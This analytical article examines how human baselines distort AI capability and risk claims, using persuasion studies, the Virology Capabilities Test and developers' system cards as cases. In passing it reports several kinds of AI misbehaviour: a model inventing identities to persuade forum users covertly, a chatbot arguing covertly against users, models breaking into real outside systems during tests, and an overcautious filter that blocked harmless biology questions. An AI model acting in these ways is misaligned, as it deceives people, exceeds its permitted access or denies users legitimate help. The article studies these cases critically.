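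Much of the network's advice still applies. Before they start, evaluators should define what they want to measure and register their plan. They should decide how large the test needs to be using power analysis, which calculates how likely a study is to detect an effect of a given size. Any human baseline should be statistically robust, and every result should include a measure of uncertainty.

The Active Site trial followed most of this advice but still had too few successes, because its power analysis assumed that 19% of controls would succeed. A larger pilot with controls could have revealed the problem and let researchers choose a main outcome that roughly half the participants reach. Suppose AI doubles the odds of success. If 5% of controls succeed, a trial needs about 510 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect with a two-sided test. If 41% succeed, it needs about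 130. An easier outcome is useful only if it still reflects the ability in question, especially when a safety decision depends on the result.

One proposal from Paskov and colleagues' interviews might reduce the problem METR encountered. Companies often introduce new software to one group of staff at a time. If they chose the order by lottery, the staff still waiting would form a control group, and nobody would have to volunteer to give up AI. The comparison would include ordinary staff doing all their usual work, but the company would still need to check which other AI tools the waiting group was using.

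## One claim checked from start to finish: AI and expert persuaders

Studies of AI persuasion have often compared AI with ordinary internet users. For example, *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) used paid online participants as the human persuaders. Like the crowdworkers behind the language benchmarks, these people had no special skill at the task, so an AI's win over them doesn't show how it would do against experts. AI also did not win consistently across studies. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined earlier studies and found no overall difference between people and language models (P = 0.53).

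Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) responded to the objection by recruiting much stronger persuaders for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. The June version had the broader title "AI systems out-persuade expert humans".

In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals, such as raising the state pension age, on a scale from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation with a randomly assigned human or AI persuader and rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about something non-political. In the table, the effect is the change in agreement compared with the control group, in scale points.

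| Human persuaders | Number | Basic hourly pay | Preparation | Effect | AI's lead (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | £12 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 87 | £24 | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | Topics 7 days ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
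| Returning debaters, after coaching | 43 | £30 | 16 hours of paid research and 7 hours of practice in total | 9.7 | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |

If the researchers had compared the AI only with random online workers, they would have reported a lead almost twice as large as its lead over elite debaters.

### Who the experts were and how they were paid

All 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, but only four were world champions and 11 continental champions, so "AI beats debate champions" loosely describes a result about the group's average. Competitive debaters also usually speak in front of judges, while here they had to change the mind of the person they were typing to. The canvassers had held a median of about 10,000 conversations, but they all came from one British firm whose business was raising money.

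Both mismatches favour AI. The tournament partly tests how much they matter, because it selected people for this exact task. Roughly the best tenth of 1,154 online workers went on to face the AI in new conversations, so lucky tournament scores could not inflate their result. They did slightly worse than the debaters, which suggests that matching the experts more closely to the task would not have brought them level with the AI.

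The top four persuaders in each expert group won prizes of £1,000, £750, £500 and £250, or about £45 per debater across the 56 debaters. Their bonuses for each conversation, which rose with their persuasiveness relative to the AI, were worth more, averaging £159. Hackenburg and colleagues did not vary pay at random, so its separate effect is unknown. But the coached debaters did only five points better than the random workers, even with the combined differences in selection, pay, practice, research and coaching. Higher pay alone would have to add another four points to close the remaining gap with the AI, which seems unlikely.

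### Text chat and typing speed

The interface is a more serious concern, as it was for the physicians who had to consult by text chat. The two sides strictly alternated, for at most ten turns each, and participants could leave after the second. Persuaders could not paste text or type while they waited for a reply. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write an average of 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words in less than a second.

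Hackenburg and colleagues tested how much this mattered by limiting the AI to about 51 words and 92 seconds per message. Its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6. The restricted AI scored 4.2 points lower than the unrestricted one.

The models did not follow instructions about length reliably, so the researchers reset the target each day. If E is the debaters' average length, M the model's average so far and p the share of the data already collected, the new target is:

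(E − pM)/(1 − p)

Suppose the debaters averaged 51 words and the model has averaged 60 halfway through. Its target for the second half is then (51 − 30)/0.5, or 42 words. The method matches only the average, so individual messages could still be longer or shorter than a debater's.

Writing speed is a real advantage of AI in any campaign conducted by text, and removing it would understate what the campaign gets. But the bans on pasting and typing ahead handicap people in a way that the job would not, because a campaigner who answers text messages all day can keep prepared paragraphs and links at hand. The researchers did not test these bans separately. Their effect is probably well below 4.2 points, because the AI lost that much when its entire advantage in speed and length was removed, and a prepared paragraph rarely fits the other person's last message exactly.

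The advantage should also shrink in speech. At a typical 150 words a minute, a debater could say about 240 words in 95 seconds, which is close to the length of the AI's written messages. An AI speaking at the same speed could say no more in that time. Hackenburg and colleagues list audio, video and face-to-face conversation as open questions, although they cite earlier work in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text.

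### More facts, or just more words?

The speed limit also cut the AI's factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the human and AI groups, the average number of claims predicted persuasiveness very well (R² = 0.89, where 1 is a perfect fit). Facts seem to matter more than length. In *Just the Facts* (2026), which tested AI conversations about conspiracy theories, roughly halving the length of the AI's replies very probably preserved at least half of its effect, but telling it to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterargument weakened the effect sharply.

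But the number of facts can't be the whole explanation. Coaching raised the debaters' output by about 1.6 claims per conversation, or 54%, which implies a total of about 4.6. The speed-limited AI made 12 claims and did no better than the coached debaters. Going from 12 claims to 37 gained the AI 4.2 points, and if the same logarithmic relationship held for smaller numbers of claims, going from 4.6 to 12 would have added about 3.6. The coached debaters must have made up that difference in some other way, perhaps by choosing points that suited the person they were talking to.

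Some of the facts were also wrong. Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. A false claim that persuades counts as much as a true one in the outcome. That is fine for a claim about persuasive power, but a charity that has to tell the truth would need a comparison limited to accurate models.

### The model, the prompt and the coaching

In the opinion experiments, the AI result is an average over several models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, so it isn't inflated by choosing the model that happened to score highest. If anything, averaging lowers the AI result, because some models are more persuasive than others. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models and found Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least. The prompt in the opinion experiments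 told the models to persuade by providing information. It had done best in earlier research, so the experimenters did not choose it by looking at these results.

The AI did begin with the benefit of that research, while the debaters had to guess what would work. Coaching was meant to correct this. Over two four-hour sessions, 43 debaters could read the AI's prompt, chat with it, see how far each of their own conversations had moved someone's opinion, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. They improved by 1.0 point (interval −0.5 to 2.5). Coaching like this might therefore add up to 2.5 points, which is less than the AI's lead, though months of practice might add more.

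### Did people know they were talking to AI?

Nobody told the participants whether their partner was a person, but a 294-word reply in under a second strongly suggests an AI. When the AI had to slow down and write less, participants rated it 7.5 points more human-like.

People may be easier to persuade when they suspect they are talking to a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which a language model wrote every reply, but some participants thought they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw little point in trying to convince a chatbot. Part of the AI's 4.2-point loss under the speed limit could therefore have come from participants being less likely to suspect it was AI. Researchers could measure this by telling a random half of the participants whether their partner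 is a person or an AI.

If people also argue less with chatbots in ordinary life, the effect is a real advantage for anyone who uses a chatbot to persuade people, but it isn't evidence that the chatbot argues better.

### Opinions and real money

People can change their answer on a rating scale without giving up any money, so Hackenburg and colleagues also gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from the same firm, which had raised money for that charity for seven years. In the June version, canvassers increased the average donation by 6.4 pence compared with the control group, and AI increased it by 17.2 pence. The November revision puts AI's lead at 14.7 pence and describes AI as more than three times as effective as the canvassers.

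The lead in pence is more reliable than the ratio. In the revision, the canvassers' effect is 6.6 pence, with an interval from 1.5 to 11.6. If the lead is 14.7 pence, AI is 2.3 times as effective as the canvassers when their effect is 11.6 pence, and nearly 11 times as effective when it is 1.5 pence.

The AI in this experiment was Claude Opus 4.6, chosen because it had done best in the earlier experiments. Those experiments used separate conversations and measured a different outcome, so choosing the top performer does little to inflate its result here through luck. But the comparison is still between the best model and an average canvasser. A fairer test of a claim about the best on each side would have used the canvassers who did best in the opinion experiment.

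Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, objects that the donations were fractions of a pound and that the result may not carry over to normal giving. The firm's own record supports this objection. The firm raised £824,297 from 22,583 donors, who gave an average of about £36.50 of their own money.

### Averaging over a small number of experts

Opinion change is a single number with no threshold, so averaging many persuaders does not distort their results as it does with sensitivity and specificity. As in the diagnostic studies, the margin of error has to reflect the number of people as well as cases. The researchers' statistical model allows for this by giving each persuader a separate level of ability, but it calculates confidence intervals from the normal distribution, which makes them slightly too narrow for 19 people.

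The lead would remain statistically significant under much more pessimistic assumptions. Suppose canvassers' true effects vary with a standard deviation of four points, and the published interval included none of that variation. With the usual correction for a small group, the interval around the 5.9-point lead would run from 3.3 to 8.5. The standard deviation would have to be about 12 points to make the lead insignificant, well above the canvassers' average effect of 6.9. These calculations don't account for the possibility that another firm has better canvassers.

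The evidence about individuals is weaker. Hackenburg and colleagues report that none of 318 estimates for single human persuaders exceeded the AI's average. But their method pulls each estimate towards the average for that person's group, and the highest estimate, 9.9 points for a coached debater, is barely above that group's average of 9.7. Each debater had only about 18 conversations in the first experiment. If opinion changes vary by around 20 points between conversations, which roughly fits the published intervals, a single debater's result has a margin of error of about nine points, so the study could easily miss a few people who match the AI.

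Without the pull towards the average, three of the 318 estimates were significantly higher than the AI's. If every persuader had equalled the AI, about 16 would have been significantly higher by chance. So experts do not commonly match the AI, though a rare one might.

The other choices in the study matter less.

| Choice | Side it favours | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Debaters chose the topics | People | AI led on all ten, by 3.0 to 9.6 points |
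| More people dropped out of conversations with human persuaders in two experiments | Unclear | AI still led under worst-case assumptions about the dropouts |
| AI conversations ran for more turns | AI | The speed-limited AI had equally long conversations but lost the lead |

### How much of the lead survives

Nearly all of the claim holds up for text conversations under these rules. AI beat the average expert by four to six points, and the ban on pasting and typing ahead is the only untested handicap that might remove much of that lead. When the AI is limited to human speed, its lead depends on the opponent. Subtracting the 4.2 points that the AI lost under the speed limit leaves it about 4.0 points ahead of random online workers, 1.7 ahead of canvassers and 0.4 ahead of uncoached debaters. These figures are rough because they combine different experiments, but they suggest that the AI argues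 about as well as a top debater and writes much faster.

AI can be more persuasive within a conversation and still have less effect in a campaign if fewer people will talk to it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) separates receiving a message from accepting it, and the participants here were paid to receive it. Suppose AI moves the people it talks to by 13 points and a human campaigner moves theirs by eight, but only 2% of those approached will talk to the AI and 4% to the campaigner. The average shift among everyone approached is then 0.26 points for the AI and 0.32 for the campaigner.

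Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three conditions. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, their attitudes had shifted by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to one percentage point on a yes-or-no question. Another group had a single openly persuasive conversation, which shifted their attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. The larger shift agrees with laboratory evidence that AI can persuade people who are there to discuss the issue. The smaller one suggests that AI has much less influence on people who are using a chatbot for something else. The experiment had no human persuaders, so it doesn't contradict AI's lead over expert persuaders, but it does limit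 what that lead means in practice.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, accepts that AI outperforms experts in studies but sees no evidence of comparable influence outside them. That could mean that the skill does not transfer, or that few people have used it at scale.

Ethical rules may also make AI look weaker in experiments than it would be if people used it dishonestly. Linch cites a covert experiment on a Reddit debating forum in which GPT-4o ranked at the 98th percentile of users for changing minds. It did so partly by inventing identities, such as a trauma counsellor, so the result is weak evidence of how well it persuades honestly.

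A campaign could compare AI and human persuaders more directly by randomly assigning each voter or donor on a list to one or the other. It would have to count everyone on the list, including those who never reply, and let the humans use their normal scripts, phone calls and doorstep visits.

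## How these errors enter capability and risk claims

AI developers compare their models with human experts to advertise the models and to decide how tightly to restrict them. If a model can advise on laboratory work as well as a virologist, its developer may block some biology questions or answer them only for verified scientists. An unfair comparison can lead to the wrong safeguards. One human score that developers have used to choose safeguards comes from the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety published in April 2025.

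### How the experts scored 22%

The VCT has 322 questions, 221 of them with an image. Each question describes a situation in a virology lab and asks what went wrong or what to do next. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that 68 experts contributed over 500 questions from their own work. Other experts reviewed and edited these, and SecureBio removed any that non-experts could answer with a web search.

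| | Score | Share of experts beaten on the same questions |
|---|---|---|
| Expert virologists, average | 22.1% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version) | 33.6% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% | 81% |
| OpenAI's o3 | 43.8% | 94% |

The experts worked under better conditions than people in many other comparisons. Each answered only questions from the areas they considered their strongest, and according to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, they could use the internet. Zhang, Knight and colleagues, who later gave the test to novices, report that the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question.

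SecureBio's announcement doesn't state how many experts took the test, and the precision of the 94% figure depends on that number. The percentages in the table would fit a group of 16 or 36, among other sizes. If o3 beat 15 of 16 experts, the 95% interval for the share of all such virologists it would beat starts at 70%. If it beat 34 of 36, the interval starts at 81%.

The virologists' average of 22.1% reflects hard questions and strict scoring, so it doesn't mean that they fail to solve four-fifths of their everyday problems. Removing the questions that a web search could answer left the harder ones. A correct answer also has to include every correct option and no others. On a question with five options, someone guessing has a 20% chance of picking a single right answer but only about a 3% chance of picking the right combination.

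The answer key may favour AI because it records what a few virologists agreed on. SecureBio suggests that the models do well because their training data contains so much of this consensus. A model that has learned the majority view can outscore individual experts, as with the ambiguous items in the language benchmarks. SecureBio also noticed a few questions on which AI models' answers consistently differed from the key.

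The virologists also worked alone. The SecureBio virologist who wrote the announcement recalls getting advice from several colleagues, as a doctoral student, when an experiment failed. The result therefore shows that o3 outperforms a single virologist who has internet access and at most half an hour. This comparison is sensible for this risk, because a malicious novice would probably value even one expert adviser.

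### From the score to the safeguards

OpenAI tested o3 on an easier version of the VCT, in which people or models pick a single answer. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, point out that o3 and an earlier model, o1, both scored 59% on that version. On the version SecureBio recommends, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The experts scored 22% on the recommended version, so comparing that with o3's 59% gives a lead of 37 points instead of 22. Google had published no expert scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro's biology tests, so Reed and colleagues added them to Google's chart. Their VCT comparison has the same mismatch, which they acknowledge in a note: they paired the experts' result on the harder version with the model's result on the easier one.

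Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 includes virology questions with images among its tests for biological risk. After all the tests, Anthropic could not rule out that the model gave enough help to require the company's stricter "ASL-3" safeguards, so it applied them.

In its *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026), Anthropic considers a VCT score notable if it reaches the experts' average of 22.1%. The two are the same model, but Fable has stricter safeguards and is open to everyone, while Mythos is for vetted users. Mythos 5.1 scored 58%.

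The table shows which models would count as notable if the experts had scored higher, for example because they had more time.

| Experts' average | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (33.6%) | o3 (43.8%) | Mythos 5.1 (58%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22.1%, as measured | Notable | Notable | Notable |
| 35% | Not notable | Notable | Notable |
| 50% | Not notable | Not notable | Notable |

A moderate error in the baseline could have changed the conclusion about a model from 2024, but experts would have to score more than two and a half times as high to change it for Mythos 5.1. Recent changes to the software that runs the test matter even less, having raised one earlier Claude model's score by three points and lowered another's by four.

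The threshold also no longer helps tell new models apart. Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, already beat the median expert. Most public multiple-choice tests of biological risk have the same problem. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* reports that AI systems mostly scored below the expert baselines in early 2023 and now clearly exceed them.

Passing an expert baseline doesn't prove that a model is dangerous. A low score can help to rule a danger out, because a model that scores far below experts on a fairly easy test probably can't replace them, and a high score only removes that reassurance. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as able to give significant help to someone with basic technical training who wants to make a known weapon, but calls this a conservative judgement and says it is hard to be fully confident either way.

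The VCT result has also influenced proposals about access. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* argues for filtering dangerous topics by default and giving fuller access to people with a genuine need. Anthropic's division between Fable and Mythos follows the same principle, although the company based it on many tests besides the VCT.

### What the score implies about real ability

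The VCT gives strong evidence that models can diagnose a well-described laboratory problem. It doesn't test whether a novice would notice the problem, describe it properly or carry out the advice. SecureBio accepts that asking such detailed questions takes some expertise, but argues that manuals and the same AI models can help people learn to ask them. A laboratory trial of novices using mid-2025 models found no significant gain on its main outcome, though it could easily have missed a moderate one.

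Anthropic's tests with experts also gave less dramatic results than the VCT, on which Mythos 5.1 scores far above the average virologist. The company asked specialists to work with the model on harmful scenarios and rate its help from 0 to 4, where 3 means comparable to a knowledgeable specialist and 4 to a world-leading one. The biology experts' median rating was 2, which means that the model saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields.

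The two results can both be right because the tasks differ. A VCT question gives the relevant facts and a list of options, while a long project requires someone to choose the questions and notice mistakes. Anthropic's reviewers found that the model gave overoptimistic plans and presented guesses as figures. They also found that users who knew how to challenge it caught more of its errors. Part of the gap may come from the ratings. As far as Anthropic describes the exercise, nobody rated advice from real specialists on the same scale, so the reviewers were comparing the model with an imagined specialist. They might have given many real specialists a 2 as well. Having the reviewers also rate some human advice, without telling them its source, would show how strict they were.

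Another of Anthropic's exercises lacked a control group. Five biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against a hypothetical crop disease. Two of the biologists were specialists in plant disease and three were generalists. Graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the generalists', and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Anthropic concludes that generalists largely overcame their lack of expertise, but every team had the model, so the exercise can't show how much of this was due to AI. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without it, but METR's trial of programmers showed that such impressions can be badly wrong.

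### The cost of each kind of error

What a wrong human baseline costs depends on the direction of the error and on how the developer uses the result.

| Use of the result | Baseline too low | Baseline too high |
|---|---|---|
| Selling a product | The company wins customers with a claim that is false | The company loses sales it deserved |
| Deciding on safeguards | The company restricts a model that was safe | The company releases a dangerous model with weak safeguards |

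A company that cared only about revenue would want a low human baseline in its advertisements and a high one in its safety tests, while a company that cared only about avoiding harm to others would want the reverse.

An honest company should also require different amounts of evidence for adding safeguards to a model and for advertising that it matches experts. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the model matches experts, and that it is dangerous only if it does. Needless safeguards would cause a loss of 1 unit, and releasing a dangerous model without them would cause a loss of 20. The expected loss from a mistake is 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 with safeguards and 0.3 × 20 = 6 without them, so the company should add them. Now suppose that a false advertisement causes a loss of 3 units and that failing to advertise a real strength causes a loss of 1. The expected loss is 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 if the company advertises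 that the model matches experts and 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 if it doesn't, so the company should not advertise this.

A human baseline that exaggerates a model's ability could lead a company to restrict the model needlessly, which hurts users. Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards did similar harm by passing some harmless questions to a weaker model, although the cause was an overcautious filter and not a bad baseline. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that a change made in August 2026 cut these switches by about 85%. The people who benefited included those trying to interpret laboratory results or understand symptoms.

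Exaggeration can also discredit later warnings. If a developer announces that three models in a row outperform experts, and the comparison group turns out each time to be hurried students, officials may ignore the fourth announcement even if it is based on a good study.

It is also a mistake to dismiss every alarming result as an artifact. The VCT has real flaws, such as its consensus answer key and the fact that its experts worked alone. But a sceptic would need to show that these flaws are large enough to explain the current lead of about 36 points, and none of them obviously is. Waiting for a perfect baseline is also risky. The first model to beat the median virologist came out about 14 months before the VCT was published, so anyone could use it before there was a test to show what it could do.

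### What developers disclose about the people

STREAM, McCaslin and colleagues' standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, has 28 criteria. For human baselines, it sets a minimum requirement and a higher one for full credit.

| Topic | Minimum | Also needed for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| People | Number and qualifications | How the researchers recruited them, and any likely bias from this |
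| Results | A suitable summary of the human scores | Uncertainty, the reason for choosing that summary, and any differences from the AI's test |
| Conditions | Time allowed and resources available | Incentives, time actually spent, and any problems during the test |

These facts must appear in the model's own report, even if the original researchers published them elsewhere. STREAM grades only the reporting, so a report can get full marks for describing a bad baseline honestly.

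Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to three reports from spring 2025, which predate the standard. On each developer's best-documented test, Google at least partly met 5 of 19 applicable criteria, Anthropic 11 of 23 and OpenAI 11 of 20. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models. McCaslin and colleagues warn that such comparisons can hide danger, because each model may seem only slightly more capable than the last while the series as a whole passes expert level.

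Two reports from September 2026 give more detail but still leave out basic facts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes TroubleshootingBench, a set of 156 questions about errors in unpublished laboratory procedures. Anthropic's report includes the VCT and a task from Dyno Therapeutics in which people or models analyse RNA sequences and design new ones.

| | VCT (Anthropic) | RNA task (Anthropic) | TroubleshootingBench (OpenAI) |
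|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | Not given | 57 | 12 |
| Qualifications | "Expert" | From the leading edge of the US job market in machine learning and biology | Doctorates |
| Recruitment | Not given | Tested by Dyno since 2018 | Not given |
| Time allowed | Not given | Two to three hours at most | Not given |
| Tools | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Incentives | Not given | Mentioned but not described | Not given |
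| Human result used as a threshold | Average, 22.1% | 75th percentile and top score | 80th percentile, 36.4% |

The RNA task has the best-documented baseline. The model could use tools for up to two hours, close to the time that people had, and the data were unpublished. Anthropic also states that a second version, in which models could study earlier attempts, isn't comparable with the human results. But its conclusion that Mythos 5.1 "matches the top US labor-market performers" slightly overstates the evidence. The model's average result at predicting how sequences behave was above the 90th percentile of the 57 people, but only one of its eight attempts beat the top person, and the best of eight results partly reflects luck.

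OpenAI's threshold for TroubleshootingBench is the 80th percentile of experts' scores, which is stricter than an average but is based on only 12 experts. It is therefore close to the third-best score. There is a 7% chance (0.8¹²) that all 12 would fall below the true 80th percentile of such experts, which would make the threshold too low. GPT-6 Astra scored 48.4%, 12 points above the threshold. Without knowing whether the experts had ten minutes or two hours per question, it is hard to judge whether that lead would hold under different conditions.

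Refusals also affect these scores. OpenAI gives Astra a second, "refusal-adjusted" score of 63.5% on TroubleshootingBench. If this leaves out the questions that the model refused, as SecureBio's adjustment does, Astra refused about 24% of the test. Leaving out refusals makes sense for estimating what the model could do for someone who got past its safeguards. But the experts' score includes every question, so Astra's adjusted score is too high for comparison if the questions it refused were harder than the rest. This doesn't change the conclusion here, because Astra is above the threshold even if every refusal counts as wrong. It could matter more for Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4, which SecureBio found refused between 35% and 90% of the questions on some biology tests.

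For three newer tests of more advanced biological skills, OpenAI set thresholds partly by surveying 14 outside experts. Astra fell below all three. STREAM allows expert opinion in place of a human baseline if the developer explains the method and its uncertainties, and OpenAI acknowledges that these thresholds were difficult to set. But if a threshold is too high, a dangerous model will pass as safe. Testing even a few specialists on the same data would show whether the thresholds are realistic.

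Poor documentation is common outside biology too. *Model Evaluations Need Rigorous and Transparent Human Baselines* (Wei, 2025) reviewed 113 human baselines from AI evaluations and found shortcomings in the methods. *Position* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) offers a reporting checklist for AI tests in general.

### Risk claims with and without a human baseline

Some dangers from AI don't depend on how well people would do the same task. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra has reached its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) defines this level as the ability to discover unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them, without human direction. In one test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. This is enough to show that the model can find and exploit such flaws, and the danger to the software's owners is the same whether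 or not a human hacker would have been faster.

Actual incidents are also evidence of risk that does not depend on human scores. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" after disclosing that Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test with 41 known flaws in web-browser software, but OpenAI thinks memory may have inflated the score. In one case the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given but succeeded by using another it remembered. A single break-in also can't show how often a model would succeed.

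Other claims make no sense without a comparison.

| Claim | Comparison needed |
|---|---|
| The model broke into a protected system | None |
| The model is more capable than the previous one | The previous model on the same test |
| The model gives expert-level advice | Experts answering the same questions |
| The model helps novices do something dangerous | Similar novices without the model |
| The model can replace researchers | Researchers doing the same work |

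The last claim is the hardest to test. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI dramatically accelerates progress. The company no longer relies much on automated tests to judge this, because recent models have beaten the highest human scores on many of them. A long time horizon doesn't settle the question, since time horizons are measured mostly on tasks with clear scores. Anthropic's main evidence on replacement for Mythos 5.1 was its staff's experience of working with the model, which did not seem close to replacing them.

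That experience covers real work that no benchmark includes, so it deserves considerable weight. But the people judging the model are the ones it might replace, and they may compare its worst mistakes with their own best work. Anthropic could check for this by giving the model and some Anthropic researchers the same real tasks, then having senior staff grade the results without knowing who produced them.

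### What the rules require

Anthropic's safety policy defines its thresholds by comparison with people. For weapons, the comparison is with someone who has an undergraduate science degree and with "one of a small number of world-leading specialists". For AI research, it is with the company's own staff. As the system card states them, these definitions don't specify how many such people to test or under what conditions, so the company can decide that a model is above or below a human standard without measuring that standard.

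Outside rules don't seem to have filled this gap. Anthropic has a separate compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and its system card also assesses models against that framework. But the card doesn't say how many experts its VCT threshold is based on, how much time they had or what tools they could use. Companies may have to give regulators these details, but the rules have not yet made them public. Following the STREAM standard would make them public, but it is voluntary.

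Requiring developers to publish these details would add little work. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers for every STREAM criterion and found that a few sentences were often enough. If a detail could help someone build a weapon, STREAM lets the developer give it to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, which then confirms in the report that it has seen the detail. The number of experts and the minutes they had per question would rarely need such protection.
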